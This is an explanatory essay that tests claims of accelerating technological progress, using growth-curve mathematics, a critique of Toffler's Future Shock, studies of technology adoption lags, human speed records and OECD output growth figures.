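# Is technological progress accelerating? The argument from Toffler's Future Shock to the singularity

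## What does it mean to say that progress is accelerating?

Accelerating change is the idea that technology advances faster and faster. The American historian Henry Adams proposed a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904, extrapolating from the rate at which coal extraction doubled. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing, about the accelerating progress of technology. Alvin Toffler popularized the idea in *Future Shock* (1970). From the 1980s the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge, and later the inventor Ray Kurzweil, extended it to a technological singularity, a supposed future time when progress becomes too fast or too strange for people to foresee.

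In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) trace most of this lineage and argue that today's disagreements about the future of AI depend less on the machines than on the path people assume technological change will take. Two forecasters can agree on the current state of technology and how fast it is improving, yet make vastly different predictions for 2060, because one assumes a constant percentage growth rate and the other assumes the rate will rise.

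### Three claims under one word

Suppose a country builds its first 10 kilometres of railway in one year, 20 more in the next, 30 in the year after that, and so on. Each year adds more than the last, and most people would say that railway building is speeding up. But in proportion to its size, the network grows more slowly each year. It triples in the second year, doubles in the third, grows by 22% in the tenth and by only 2% in the hundredth.

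A stronger claim is that the network grows exponentially, by a constant percentage such as 7% every year. Its yearly additions rise too, since 7% of a long network is more track than 7% of a short one. The strongest claim is that the percentage itself rises, say from 1% a year to 2% and then 4%.

These cases differ in their relative growth rate, which is the increase per unit of time divided by the current size. This rate falls for the railway, stays constant for an exponential, and rises only under the strongest claim. Under the strict definition that the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) uses in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, growth is super-exponential only if this rate rises without limit, so that the curve eventually overtakes every exponential. An economy whose growth rises from 2% to 3% a year and stays there does not meet this definition, because it has sped up once and then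 grows exponentially at the higher rate. No finite run of data can prove that a rate will rise forever, so evidence can show only that it has risen so far.

Writers on the subject easily move between these claims, because any quantity that grows by a constant percentage also adds more each year. Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009) lists nine meanings of "technological singularity", and its entry for accelerating change groups "exponential or superexponential" growth together. In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, Eliezer Yudkowsky described a school of thought whose core claim is that change is faster now than 500 years ago, and was faster then than 5,000 years ago. Its bolder claim is that technology follows smooth curves, "typically exponential", which people can use for prediction, but even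 this is a claim about constant percentage growth. Toffler went further when he wrote of economic output in the rich countries that "the doubling times are shrinking". Yet his figure for scientific journals and articles, a doubling about every fifteen years, describes plain exponential growth on its own.

### Doubling times

A constant relative growth rate k gives the curve A(t) = A₀e^(kt), where A₀ is the starting level. The quantity has doubled when e^(kT) = 2, so the doubling time is T = ln 2 / k, or about 0.693/k. The starting level doesn't affect the doubling time, so the quantity takes as long to go from 1 to 2 as from 1,000 to 2,000. If k is expressed as a percentage, the doubling time is about 69.3/k, which the "rule of 70" rounds up to 70/k. In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Ed Felten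 gives the examples of a bank balance growing at 1% a year, which doubles in about 70 years, and an economy growing at 3%, which doubles in about 23.

The k in the formula is a continuous rate, which compounds at every instant, so the rule of 70 becomes less accurate when a large yearly percentage is used instead. Felten says computing capacity grows 60% a year and doubles every 18 months, whereas the rule of 70 would give a doubling time of 14 months.

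Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles about every two years, is the usual example of exponential growth. Gordon Moore put the doubling time at one year in 1965 and lengthened it to two years in 1975, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. Even at the slower pace, each year adds more components than the one before.

Felten also wrote that virtually nothing in the natural or human world grows super-exponentially. The AI researcher Paul Christiano disagreed in a comment under the post. He pointed out that population once grew at 0.001% a year, later at 0.01%, then at 0.1% and then at 1%. By the rule of 70, those rates mean doubling times of roughly 70,000, 7,000, 700 and 70 years. Christiano's round numbers are more an illustration than a data set, but they show what super-exponential growth, the strongest claim, would look like.

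Doubling times shrink only if the relative growth rate rises, and increasing acceleration does not guarantee that. *Jolting Technologies* (2025), a paper on AI capabilities, looks for increasing acceleration, which it calls a "jolt" (in calculus, a positive third derivative), but acknowledges that a jolt is not sufficient. For example, if a quantity grows as the cube of time, its acceleration keeps increasing, but its relative growth rate, 3/t, keeps falling, so each doubling takes longer than the last.

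### Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic curves

An exponential grows at a rate proportional to its size, dA/dt = kA. The simplest hyperbola grows at a rate proportional to the square of its size, dA/dt = kA², so its relative growth rate is kA, which rises with the level. The curve 100/(100 − t), with t in years, is such a hyperbola with k = 0.01. It grows by 1% a year at level 1, 2% at level 2, and 8% at level 8. The table compares this curve with an exponential that doubles every 50 years, a steady growth rate of about 1.4% a year.

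| Year | Exponential | Hyperbola | Hyperbola's growth rate, % a year | Time to the hyperbola's next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 50 years |
| 25 | 1.41 | 1.33 | 1.3 | 37.5 years |
| 50 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.0 | 25 years |
| 75 | 2.83 | 4.00 | 4.0 | 12.5 years |
| 87.5 | 3.36 | 8.00 | 8.0 | 6.25 years |
| 99 | 3.94 | 100.00 | 100.0 | 6 months |
| 100 | 4.00 | no finite value | – | – |

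Each doubling of the hyperbola takes half the time left before year 100, so the doubling times (50 years, 25, 12.5 and so on) add up to exactly a century. The curve therefore has a vertical asymptote at year 100, which means it rises above every finite value as that date approaches. Super-exponential growth doesn't always have an asymptote. Ord gives the example of a quantity that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the next, which can keep growing faster for ever and still be finite at every date.

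For the first fifty years the exponential is slightly ahead, but never by more than about 6%. A forecaster with noisy data at year 50 would struggle to tell which curve the world was on. By year 100, the exponential has reached 4 and the other curve has gone to infinity.

Nielsen (2017), in *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future*, fits hyperbolas to world population and output. He objects to using doubling times for anything except exponential growth, because on other curves the doubling time changes over time. For example, when a hyperbola is growing by 1% a year, the rule of 70 gives a doubling time of 70 years, but the curve doubles in 50. The objection seems right as a warning about projections, but the strongest claim of acceleration predicts that doubling times will change, so measuring them at several dates is a fair way to test it.

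Logistic growth begins almost exponentially and levels off at a ceiling. The physicist Theodore Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, explains that the growth is proportional both to what has already accumulated and to what remains. The formula is X(t) = M/(1 + e^(−α(t − t₀))), where M is the ceiling, t₀ the date of the midpoint and α the steepness. The relative growth rate is α(1 − X/M), which is close to α while X is small and declines from the start. The yearly additions still rise until the midpoint, so a logistic curve is accelerating in the railway sense for the first half of its climb. It is also hard to distinguish from an exponential early on. By Modis's figures, when the curve has reached 13% of its ceiling, the exponential it resembled at the start is only 15% above it.

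### How the curves look on a chart

On an ordinary chart, equal vertical distances represent equal amounts. If the exponential in the table continues for 500 years, it reaches 64 at year 300, 512 at year 450 and 1,024 at year 500. The first three centuries therefore lie in the bottom sixteenth of the chart and the last fifty years fill the top half, so the curve seems to have turned upward only recently. If the chart ends at year 300 instead, the last fifty years, when the level rises from 32 to 64, again fill the top half. The curve looks the same, but the upturn seems to come two centuries earlier.

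In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay first posted on his blog The Technium about 2006, the writer Kevin Kelly argued that an exponential on an ordinary chart appears to shoot up at whatever date the chart ends. People at any point in the past could therefore have concluded that the great leap was happening to them. Modis similarly objects to Kurzweil's talk of the "knee" of an exponential, because an exponential has no knee and the apparent one moves earlier or later when the chart-maker changes the vertical scale.

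A logarithmic scale removes the illusion because it gives equal heights to equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 2 is as tall as the step from 512 to 1,024. (Only the vertical axis is logarithmic here, and time runs on an ordinary scale. Kelly calls this a log-log graph, but that term properly means a chart with both axes logarithmic.) The exponential doubles every 50 years, so it makes a straight line, whose steepness is its relative growth rate. The hyperbola takes 50 years to double the first time, 25 the second and 12.5 the third, so it bends upward. The logistic curve and the railway both bend the other way and flatten out, although the railway never reaches a ceiling. Only a line that bends upward on this chart shows a rising percentage growth rate.

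A hyperbola has no knee either, though on an ordinary chart it looks even more as if it had one. Nielsen shows this by plotting the reciprocal. For the curve in the table, the reciprocal is 1/A = 1 − t/100, a straight line that falls from 1 to 0 over the century, so no point on it separates a slow period from a fast one.

### Why progress has no natural unit

The claim that technological progress is accelerating assumes that progress is a quantity that can be measured, but it has no unit of its own in the way that distance has kilometres. Toffler admitted that there is "no absolute way to measure change" and defined its rate as the number of events in a fixed interval, so the rate depends on what someone decides to count as an event.

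Whether progress appears to be accelerating can depend on the scale used to measure it. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved along a roughly straight line in Elo, the standard rating system. People sometimes cite this as a case of merely linear progress. But an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, in which the ratio between two players' strengths gives the odds of one beating the other. An extra 400 points multiplies those odds by ten. The programs have therefore improved linearly in Elo and exponentially in odds, and it is hard to say which is the real rate of progress. The choice of scale also affects the strongest claim, that progress is super-exponential. If the logarithm of a quantity grows exponentially, the quantity itself grows super-exponentially, but someone who published the logarithm would report a constant percentage growth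 rate.

For a starker example, suppose a machine breaks down once an hour, and engineers reduce the breakdown rate by the same amount every year until it reaches zero in year 100. Progress is linear when measured by the breakdown rate, but the average time between breakdowns in year t is 100/(100 − t) hours, which is the hyperbola in the table. It goes to infinity in year 100, when the machine stops breaking down. Ord uses a similar pair of measures to show that a curve can have a vertical asymptote without anything impossible happening.

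Nobody can plot progress directly, so people plot proxies for it. Record travel speeds are exact but track only one ability. Economic output covers everything with a price, but it also rises when more people work. Counts of books and scientific articles measure activity, and Toffler acknowledged that not every book adds to knowledge. Computing power is easy to count, but ten times as many operations don't necessarily make anything ten times as useful. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) uses the performance of individual technologies, and cites studies from 1965 to 2016 in which that performance improved exponentially, at constant yearly rates. Lists of historical milestones cover far more kinds of progress than any of these measures, but they depend on who compiled them.

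The most prominent stand-in for progress in AI is task length, or the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a system succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50%. Ord points out that this is somewhat like a time between failures. It could in principle rise towards infinity if systems became perfectly reliable at the kinds of task tested, even if they still lacked abilities that the test leaves out.

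## What did Alvin Toffler argue in Future Shock?

*Future Shock* is mainly about what happens to people when the world around them changes faster than they can adjust. Alvin Toffler, an American journalist, took accelerating technology as his first premise. By his own account, he coined the term "future shock" in a 1965 article for the magazine *Horizon*, then spent five years visiting universities, laboratories and government agencies and interviewing hundreds of people. Boing Boing's *Why all of us need to be futurists* (2016) quotes a passage from the *Horizon* article that asks readers to imagine a whole society, including its "most traditional members", suddenly moved into a new world. The book repeats the passage almost word for word but changes "most traditional" to "most irrational".

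Only Alvin's name appeared on the cover of *Future Shock*, but in the acknowledgments he called the work of his wife, Heidi, the most important influence on the book apart from his own, and described it as "in large measure, her book as well as mine". Her obituary in the Los Angeles Times, *She saw the world to come* (2019), credits her with much of the research and editing, and notes that she belatedly became a co-author. As a young couple they had worked in Cleveland factories, she on an assembly line at an aluminium foundry and he as a welder, and had seen up close the industrial society whose end they later announced.

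### The 800th lifetime

Toffler divides the last 50,000 years into about 800 lifetimes of roughly 62 years each. People spent 650 of them in caves. They have had writing for about the last 70, and large numbers of them have seen print only in the last six. They have been able to measure time precisely only in the last four, and have had electric motors only in the last two. Most of the goods that Toffler's first readers used every day date from the 800th lifetime, their own.

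This is a vivid way to say that the novelties are concentrated near the end. It is weak as a measurement, because Toffler chose the novelties, and a list of things that matter to a reader in 1970 will favour recent ones. It also doesn't give a growth rate, because it doesn't measure how large a step printing was compared with writing.

He also argued that the 800th lifetime differed in kind from earlier ones. Farming had employed most people for ten thousand years, but by the late 1960s it employed fewer than 15% of workers in a dozen major countries and under 6% in the United States. Around 1956, white-collar workers became the majority of the American non-farm labour force. He called the coming stage "super-industrialism". Events also affected more distant places. The Peloponnesian War meant nothing to people in Mexico or Japan at the time, while the war in Vietnam set off protests in Stockholm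 and affected financial transactions in Zurich. But he considered the pace of change the most important difference.

Toffler quotes a more testable version of the point from the economist Kenneth Boulding, who said that for many statistical series on human activity, the date that divides history into two equal parts lies "well within living memory". Boulding added that almost as much had happened since his birth as in all the time before it.

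Steady exponential growth is enough to produce this result, because the last doubling always accounts for half of the total. At 1.4% a year, the total doubles every fifty years, so at any date half of everything has happened within the lifetime of a fifty-year-old. Steady growth can also account for Toffler's remark that 90% of all the scientists who ever lived are now alive. If the number of scientists ever trained doubles every fifteen years, and each lives for fifty years after training, then 90% of them are alive at any date.

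Boulding's midpoint does imply some acceleration, though, over a long enough history. If a total had doubled every fifty years since the time of Julius Caesar, it would have doubled about forty times, a trillionfold increase. Few series on human activity can have grown that much, so for most of those two thousand years growth must have been far slower than 1.4% a year. The relative growth rate therefore rose at some point, but the midpoint can't show whether it was still rising in 1970.

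### Why technology would feed on itself

Toffler attributed what he called the "accelerative thrust" to a cycle of innovation. Someone has a feasible idea, someone puts it to practical use, and the use spreads through society. People who live and work with the new technology then get further ideas from it, which starts the cycle again.

Toffler argued that new machines lead to further inventions in several ways. People can combine a new machine with existing ones, as they combined the computer with sensors, radio links and power sources to make space flight possible. Machines also have to be changed to fit together, which prompts more invention. And machines alter how people think. In Toffler's examples, the clock came before Newton's picture of the universe as clockwork, and the computer prompted new ideas about how people learn, remember and make decisions.

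Toffler describes knowledge as the fuel for this engine. He argues that writing, movable type and the computer each raised the rate at which people acquire it, and he offers the chemical elements as a rough check. Chemists knew 12 by about Gutenberg's time, found some seventy more over the next 450 years, and after 1900 isolated a new one every three years, about twice as many a year as before. But the list had grown to about 82 by then, so it was still growing by roughly 0.4% a year, the same as its average over the previous 450 years. On these figures, as in the earlier railway example, the number added each year rose but the percentage growth rate did not.

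Technology can feed on itself in a loop without its doubling time shrinking. If each turn of the loop doubles the stock of technology and takes forty years, the stock grows exponentially with a constant doubling time of forty years. The doubling time shrinks only if the turns get shorter or each turn multiplies the stock by more than the last, and Toffler argued that both happen.

To support his case for the larger multiplication, Toffler wrote that the number of possible combinations "rises exponentially" as the number of machines or techniques "rises arithmetically". This is correct if combinations can be of any size. There are 2ⁿ − n − 1 ways to choose two or more from n machines, so each additional machine roughly doubles the total. If only pairs count, there are n(n − 1)/2 combinations, and that number grows much more slowly.

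| Machines | Possible pairs | Possible combinations of any size |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 1,013 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,048,555 |
| 30 | 435 | 1,073,741,793 |

With one new machine a year, the number of pairs grows by a smaller percentage each year, so the exponential growth comes entirely from the large combinations. Most of those are useless, such as a typewriter joined to a plough, a refrigerator and a telescope. Someone has to discover which of the billion or so combinations in the last row are worth building, and looking at them all would take 34 years at one a second.

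Toffler goes further and says that each new combination may itself count as a "super-machine". Taken literally, this turns 10 machines into 1,023 after one round, and the number of combinations in the next round has 308 digits. Technology has never grown like that, which suggests that the supply of possible combinations doesn't limit it. If engineers can test a thousand combinations a year and one in a hundred works, they find ten good ones a year, whether a million or a billion remain untried. They find more only if there are more engineers, tests get faster, or they get better at guessing which combinations to test.

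Toffler's combinations argument explains why inventors need not run out of things to try, but not why they should succeed at a rising rate. He did describe a growing research industry, and new knowledge and computers plausibly help inventors guess which combinations will work, but these are separate claims that each need their own evidence. He treated the work of adapting machines to one another only as a stimulus to further innovation, although it also takes time and effort.

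### Was the loop getting shorter?

Toffler also argued that each turn of the loop was taking less time. In his examples from the past, two thousand years passed between Apollonius's work on conic sections and their use in engineering. An English inventor patented a typewriter in 1714, but typewriters were not sold commercially for another century and a half. A machine that mowed, threshed and bagged grain was invented in 1836, but no such machine was marketed until the 1930s. By 1970, he wrote, such delays were "almost unthinkable".

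For systematic evidence, Toffler cited two studies that together covered the process from discovery to widespread use. Frank Lynn examined twenty major innovations, including frozen food, antibiotics and integrated circuits, and found that the average time from a scientific discovery to a useful technology had fallen by more than 60% since the beginning of the twentieth century. Robert Young of the Stanford Research Institute studied how long household appliances took to go from their first sale to peak production. Those introduced in the United States before 1920, such as the vacuum cleaner and the refrigerator, took an average of 34 years, while those introduced between 1939 and 1959, such as television and the electric frying pan, took eight.

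Young's comparison, at least as Toffler reports it, has a serious flaw. Toffler's notes list Young's report as undated, but it can't be later than 1970, when the book came out. By then an appliance from 1939 had been on sale for 31 years and one from 1959 for only 11, so no product in the second group could have shown a lag of 34 years, even if that was still the normal lag. A product introduced in 1955 and due to peak in 1989 would have been left out or averaged in using an earlier, temporary peak. The eight-year figure is therefore biased downward. The bias need not explain the whole fall, because the older products in the group could still have shown a lag of 20 years, but the two averages alone can't show how much of the fall is real.

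Lynn's list raises a similar doubt because it contains only innovations that had already succeeded by the 1960s. A discovery from 1940 that would take sixty years to become useful could not be on it. Toffler's anecdotes have the same bias, since the discoveries of his own day that were slow to become useful had not yet done so.

The closest later test of Young's claim is Van den Bulte's *New Product Diffusion Acceleration* (2000), which covers 31 electrical household products in the United States from 1923 to 1996. Van den Bulte estimated each product's eventual ceiling together with its speed of adoption, instead of waiting for a peak. A product that reached 5% of households in 1946 took an estimated 13.8 years to climb from 10% to 90% of its ceiling, compared with 6.9 years for one that reached 5% in 1980. This acceleration of about 2% a year is slower than the more than fourfold change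 between Young's two groups, although the two researchers measured different stretches of a product's life.

Van den Bulte also found that rising purchasing power, the business cycle, demographic change and the kinds of product on sale explained almost all of the variation in how fast households adopted products. Once he had allowed for these, no trend remained. Households bought things faster largely because they could afford to, which is a simpler explanation than a self-accelerating loop. Economic growth is part of Toffler's story too, so the result doesn't refute him, but it explains the faster adoption without assuming that people had become quicker to respond to novelty.

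Product cycles did not always get shorter, even for computers. *PC Product Lives Getting Shorter?* (1998), a summary from INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, describes a study of 600 manufacturers and 2,800 brand models. Sales of 8-bit personal computers peaked after 11 years, and sales of their 16-bit successors peaked after 14. Sales of 32-bit machines had not peaked by 1992, so any average based on time to peak would have had to exclude them.

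#### Two centuries of adoption lags

Economists have since measured how long technologies took to go from invention to use in many countries. Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, used data on 15 technologies in 166 countries from 1820 to 2003. They inferred when each country adopted a technology from the shape of its usage curve, which is steep soon after adoption and then flattens. They estimated, for example, that merchant steam and motor ships reached the United States in 1813, 25 years after the first American steamboat patent, and Nigeria in 1959. Of 1,278 country-technology pairs, nearly a third gave implausible adoption dates, more than ten years before the invention itself, and only 836 gave results that were both plausible and precise.

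The average lag in these was 47 years (45 in the published version, Comin and Hobijn, 2010). The lag was 4.3 years shorter for technologies invented a decade later, and it shrank at almost the same rate before and after 1950. This supports Toffler's view that new technologies were spreading faster, over a much longer period than his own product examples could cover. It doesn't support the idea that the trend changed suddenly in his generation's lifetime.

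The trend also can't continue forever, as Comin and Hobijn acknowledge. At that slope, an average lag of 47 years would fall to zero in about 110 years, and it couldn't fall further because countries can't adopt a technology before it is invented.

A recent update avoids this by measuring the decline as a percentage. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a working paper for the World Intellectual Property Organization, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026) extended the data to 31 technologies in 139 countries. They found that the lag falls by about 1.1% for each later year of invention, which halves it roughly every 62 years. But poorer countries account for much of that decline. In advanced economies, which Toffler was writing about, the lag falls by about 0.7% a year and takes about a century to halve.

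The newest technologies seem to have spread extraordinarily quickly, but Fink and colleagues use different starting points for different technologies. Third-generation mobile networks took an average of seven years to reach the countries in the sample, and fourth-generation networks took two, both counted from commercial launch. Electric cars took 37 years, counted from a 1973 prototype. Solar power took 56 years, counted from a laboratory cell made in 1954, before Toffler called long delays almost unthinkable.

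They also restricted the sample to technologies that both rich and poor countries have widely adopted. A recent invention could qualify only if it had spread fast, so the sample has the same problem as Young's appliances, on a larger scale. The much steeper decline they report for inventions after 1990, about 5.7% a year, is based entirely on three generations of mobile network. Together, the later studies make it likely that adoption lags have shortened, but more slowly than Toffler's figures implied and with large exceptions.

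### A limit on adaptation

Toffler focused on how all this affects people. He compared future shock to culture shock, the disorientation travellers feel where familiar cues no longer work. Unlike a traveller, someone whose own society has changed cannot go home.

To explain how faster social change harms people, Toffler pictures a life as a channel through which "situations" flow. Each situation involves things, a place, people, an organization and ideas. When society changes faster, each situation is shorter, so more of them pass through the channel in a year and the person has to switch attention more often. A growing share of situations are also new, so experience is less help. Both effects require the person to make more decisions. Toffler thought the speed of change could do damage regardless of its direction, so even welcome changes would be a burden if they came too quickly.

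Toffler argued that the demands of change at some point exceed what people can handle. He warned that humanity faced "a massive adaptational breakdown" unless it learned to control the rate of change. He considered future shock a real sickness that many people already had, and expected millions of psychologically normal people to experience it before the twenty-first century.

This conclusion requires only a weak claim about growth. If people can absorb only a fixed amount of change each year, a steadily rising amount will eventually exceed that limit, even if the percentage growth rate falls. The conclusion depends far more on the limit staying fixed, or at least rising more slowly than change does. People who grow up with rapid change might handle more of it than their parents could. Toffler had no measurement of the limit, and he admitted that science lacked "even an adequate theory of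 adaptation".

He acknowledged that change was hard to measure, noting that researchers could measure the flow of blood far better than the spread of a rumour. He also asked readers to take "will" to mean "probably" and to treat his dates with caution. Even so, he appealed to "widespread agreement" among experts that many social processes were speeding up. He suggested that any outdated facts in the book would help to verify its thesis, but facts go out of date even when the rate of change is steady.

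Toffler was describing a steep rise, not a mathematical singularity. He wrote that a graph of travel speeds would "leap vertically off the page", but he gave no date at which anything became infinite. He was concerned about human limits, and he thought people could avoid reaching them by slowing and steering change. He proposed public assemblies to debate long-term goals, better forecasting, and schools that prepared children for the future. These proposals would make little sense if acceleration were an unalterable law.

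### Reception and the missing breakdown

Random House had printed the hardcover of *Future Shock* fifteen times by April 1971, and the book went on to sell more than five million copies, according to the Los Angeles Times. Kirkus Reviews (1970) called it a "significant compendium" of soft futurology, which deals with the human side of technological progress, but noted that Toffler added some "sure-fire scare topics" such as cyborgs and rented people. Gary Small, a neuroscientist who read it that summer before starting university, told Air Mail that it had seemed "like the bridge between science and science fiction" (*back to the future*, 2020).

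The book's forecasts have a mixed record. The Los Angeles Times counts genetic engineering, virtual reality, a society run on computers and a worrying sense of information overload among the successes. The undersea cities and space colonies it predicted were never built, and recessions continued, though the Tofflers believed the economy would not turn down again.

Toffler's central forecast was less accurate than his predictions about gadgets. He expected mass disorientation within thirty years, but by 2000 people in the rich countries had taken up personal computers, mobile phones and the internet without it. Future shock never became a recognized psychiatric diagnosis, although he had said that medicine could describe it.

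Defenders have several answers. *The Toffler Legacy*, from Toffler Associates, the consulting firm the couple co-founded, calls the central thesis "absolutely true", but identifies it as the replacement of the industrial age by a knowledge economy. That was certainly one of their themes, but its success doesn't support their separate claim that acceleration would overwhelm people. Marina Gorbis of the Institute for the Future, quoted by Boing Boing, argued after Toffler's death that the public needed to practise thinking about the future more than ever, which defends his remedy more than his forecast.

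A better defence is that the forecast was conditional. Toffler predicted a breakdown only if people failed to bring change under control, and he knew that a forecast can lead people to prevent what it predicts. But nobody set up his assemblies on the scale he wanted or deliberately slowed technology as a whole, so this defence does little to explain why the breakdown didn't happen. One could also reply that the harm came in a milder form, as anxiety, distraction and overload. That may well be true, but it makes future shock a matter of degree, and without a measure of it from before 1970, it is hard to say whether people suffer from it more than they used to.

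If the breakdown did not come, either change stopped accelerating or people could adapt to more of it than Toffler supposed. The household data at least partly support the second explanation. Americans took up new appliances in half the time an earlier generation needed, which suggests they had not reached the limit of their ability to adapt, though buying a machine quickly doesn't prove that they found it easy to live with.

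## Did the trends Toffler cited go on speeding up?

One possible reason the breakdown never came is that change stopped accelerating. Toffler supported his case for acceleration with figures on travel, output, cities, energy, books, chemistry and science, and he called the pattern in them "absolutely clear and unmistakable". Because he chose these series, what has happened to them since is a fair test of his evidence, though it doesn't cover every technology invented after 1970.

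A series needs figures for at least two successive periods to show that doubling times are shrinking. Some of Toffler's evidence doesn't allow even this test. He quotes the biologist Julian Huxley, who held that people in the early Stone Age took 50,000 years to make inventions of a magnitude that later took a thousand years, and then a century. Huxley didn't explain how to judge which inventions are of equal magnitude, so nobody can extend his series to the present.

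### Travel speed

Toffler's most dramatic series is the top speed people have travelled at. The table adds the doubling times his figures imply and the record since. He dates orbital flight only to "the 1960's", so the table uses 1961, the year of Yuri Gagarin's flight.

| Date | Fastest travel | Miles per hour | Doubling time since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6000 BC | Camel caravan | 8 | – |
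| 1600 BC | Chariot | 20 | 3,300 years |
| 1880 | Steam locomotive | 100 | 1,500 years |
| 1938 | Aeroplane | 400 | 29 years |
| 1958 | Aeroplane | 800 | 20 years |
| 1961 | Space capsule in orbit | 18,000 | 8 months |
| 1969 | Apollo 10, returning from the Moon | 24,791 | 17 years |
| 2026 | Apollo 10 still holds the record | 24,791 | no increase |

Up to 1961, the human speed record rose exactly as the strongest claim of acceleration predicts. If speed had kept doubling every eight months, astronauts would have reached the speed of light around 1971. But by the time *Future Shock* came out, the doubling time had already lengthened to 17 years, and the record set in 1969 still stands.

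The crew of Apollo 10 set the human speed record in May 1969, and the figure in the table comes from NASA. Guinness World Records' *Fastest speed achieved by humans* gives a slightly higher one, 24,816 mph. The best chance to beat the record came in April 2026, when Artemis II took four astronauts around the Moon. OPB's *Artemis II astronauts return from moon with a splashdown* (2026) gave a projected re-entry speed of 24,661 mph, just short of the record, and an early assessment by NASA (2026) found that the capsule entered the atmosphere within one mile per hour of predictions.

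According to Dawn's *Artemis astronaut describes charring on heat shield*, NASA officials put the top speed at 24,664 mph, but one of the astronauts, Victor Glover, said the onboard screens had shown Mach 38.89, or 29,839 mph, and that NASA might release a new figure. The two figures probably describe the same speed, because a Mach number is a multiple of the local speed of sound, which is lower in colder air. Mach 38.89 is 29,839 mph in air at room temperature, but only about 24,000 to 25,000 mph in the very cold air some 80 kilometres up. Even if the higher speed were correct, the doubling time since 1969 would be about 210 years.

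The human speed record stopped rising where it did largely because of gravity. A capsule in low orbit moves at about 17,500 mph however advanced it is, and one that falls back from the Moon arrives at just under 25,000 mph. Rockets therefore took the record from 800 mph to these speeds almost at once, and later capsules on the same journeys could not go much faster. The next big increase probably won't come until a crew returns from somewhere more distant, such as Mars.

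#### What the speed series joins together

In *Re-Reading Future Shock 50 Years On* (Resilience, 2020), the futurist Andrew Curry objects that Toffler's speed series does not compare like with like, and that readers could have seen this in 1970. A caravan carried goods across a desert, while a space capsule carried one or two people around the planet and back to where they started. Toffler also mixes averages with top speeds. He follows only the record holder, so his series can never fall, even when ordinary travellers become slower. By his own account, English mail coaches in 1784 averaged 10 mph, half the speed of a chariot 3,400 years earlier.

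The first date is doubtful too, because people probably domesticated camels thousands of years after 6000 BC. If caravans began around 2500 BC, the first doubling time drops to about 700 years, which is shorter than the second. Growth in the series then slows down before it speeds up.

The fall in doubling time from 1,500 years to 29 also depends on where the periods begin. Toffler says that the first steam locomotive, in 1825, had a top speed of only 13 mph. On his figures, the record was therefore still about 20 mph in 1825 and rose to 100 mph over the next 55 years, doubling every 24 years. The next two periods have doubling times of 29 and 20 years. So the record stood still for more than three thousand years, grew exponentially at a fairly steady rate from 1825 to 1958, doubling about every 25 years, then jumped when rockets arrived and stopped rising.

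Airliners are a fairer series because they are the same kind of machine doing the same job throughout. According to AVweb's *Is Supersonic Just A Loser?*, their speed doubled with the Douglas DC-3 and almost doubled again with the piston airliners built after the Second World War. The first jet airliner, the Comet, was nearly 50% faster still and passed 500 mph. The fastest airliners now fly at about 570 mph, and AVweb says such speeds had not materially changed in 45 years.

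Many airliners have even become slower. The aeronautics professor Mark Drela gives cruising speeds of 480 to 510 knots, compared with 525 for the Boeing 707 of the 1960s, in MIT School of Engineering's *Why hasn’t commercial air travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?*, posted in 2009. The change is mainly due to fuel use, because newer engines save fuel by moving more air at a lower speed, which works best in a slower aircraft. A slower aircraft's wings can also be less swept back, which makes it lighter and cheaper.

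Concorde, which flew at about 1,320 mph from 1976 to 2003, was the exception, and it had no successor. Noise was a large part of the problem. BNN Bloomberg's *Supersonic flight is making a comeback decades after the Concorde* (2026) recounts that American officials tested public tolerance in 1964 with 1,253 sonic booms over Oklahoma City, and in 1973 effectively banned civilian supersonic flight over land. The US aviation regulator now wants to replace that ban with a noise limit and aims to finish the rules by mid-2027.

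Aviation kept improving. Airlines wanted cheaper flights more than faster ones, and engineers made planes much more fuel-efficient. So a technology can go on feeding on itself, as Toffler described, while the number he plotted stays flat.

### Economic output

Toffler reported that output in the rich countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) grew by 4.5 to 5% a year from 1960 to 1968. Output growing at that rate doubles in 14 to 16 years, so his "about every fifteen years" is right. He added that "the doubling times are shrinking", but a single average for eight years can't show that.

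FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, publishes yearly figures for OECD growth. In its *Gross Domestic Product by Expenditure in Constant Prices*, growth in the 1960s is somewhat higher than Toffler's figure but has no upward trend. Growth was 5.7% in 1962, peaked at 6.3% in 1964, and was 5.5% in 1969. The table averages that series by decade and adds output per person from FRED's *Constant GDP per capita for OECD Members*.

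| Period | Growth of output, % a year | Doubling time at that rate | Growth per person, % a year | Yearly increase per person, 2010 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s (total output from 1962) | 5.4 | 13 years | 3.7 | 490 |
| 1970s | 3.7 | 19 years | 2.3 | 420 |
| 1980s | 2.9 | 24 years | 2.3 | 510 |
| 1990s | 2.6 | 27 years | 2.0 | 540 |
| 2000s | 1.8 | 39 years | 0.9 | 290 |
| 2010s (total output to 2016) | 2.0 | 34 years | 1.4 | 500 |

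The doubling times grew longer in every decade until the 2000s, which ended in a financial crisis, and growth recovered only slightly afterwards. Output in these countries rose 3.4-fold from 1969 to 2016. Doubling every fifteen years would have raised it almost ninefold. Growth in the OECD area was 1.8% in 2025, according to the OECD's *G20 GDP growth fourth quarter 2025* (2026), and DevelopmentAid's *OECD GDP growth edges up to 0.5% in the second quarter* (2026) reports 2.3% for the year to mid-2026.

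Slower population growth explains part of the slowdown in total output growth, but growth per person fell as well. Output per person doubled in the 25 years from 1960 to 1985 but did not double again in the 39 years to 2024.

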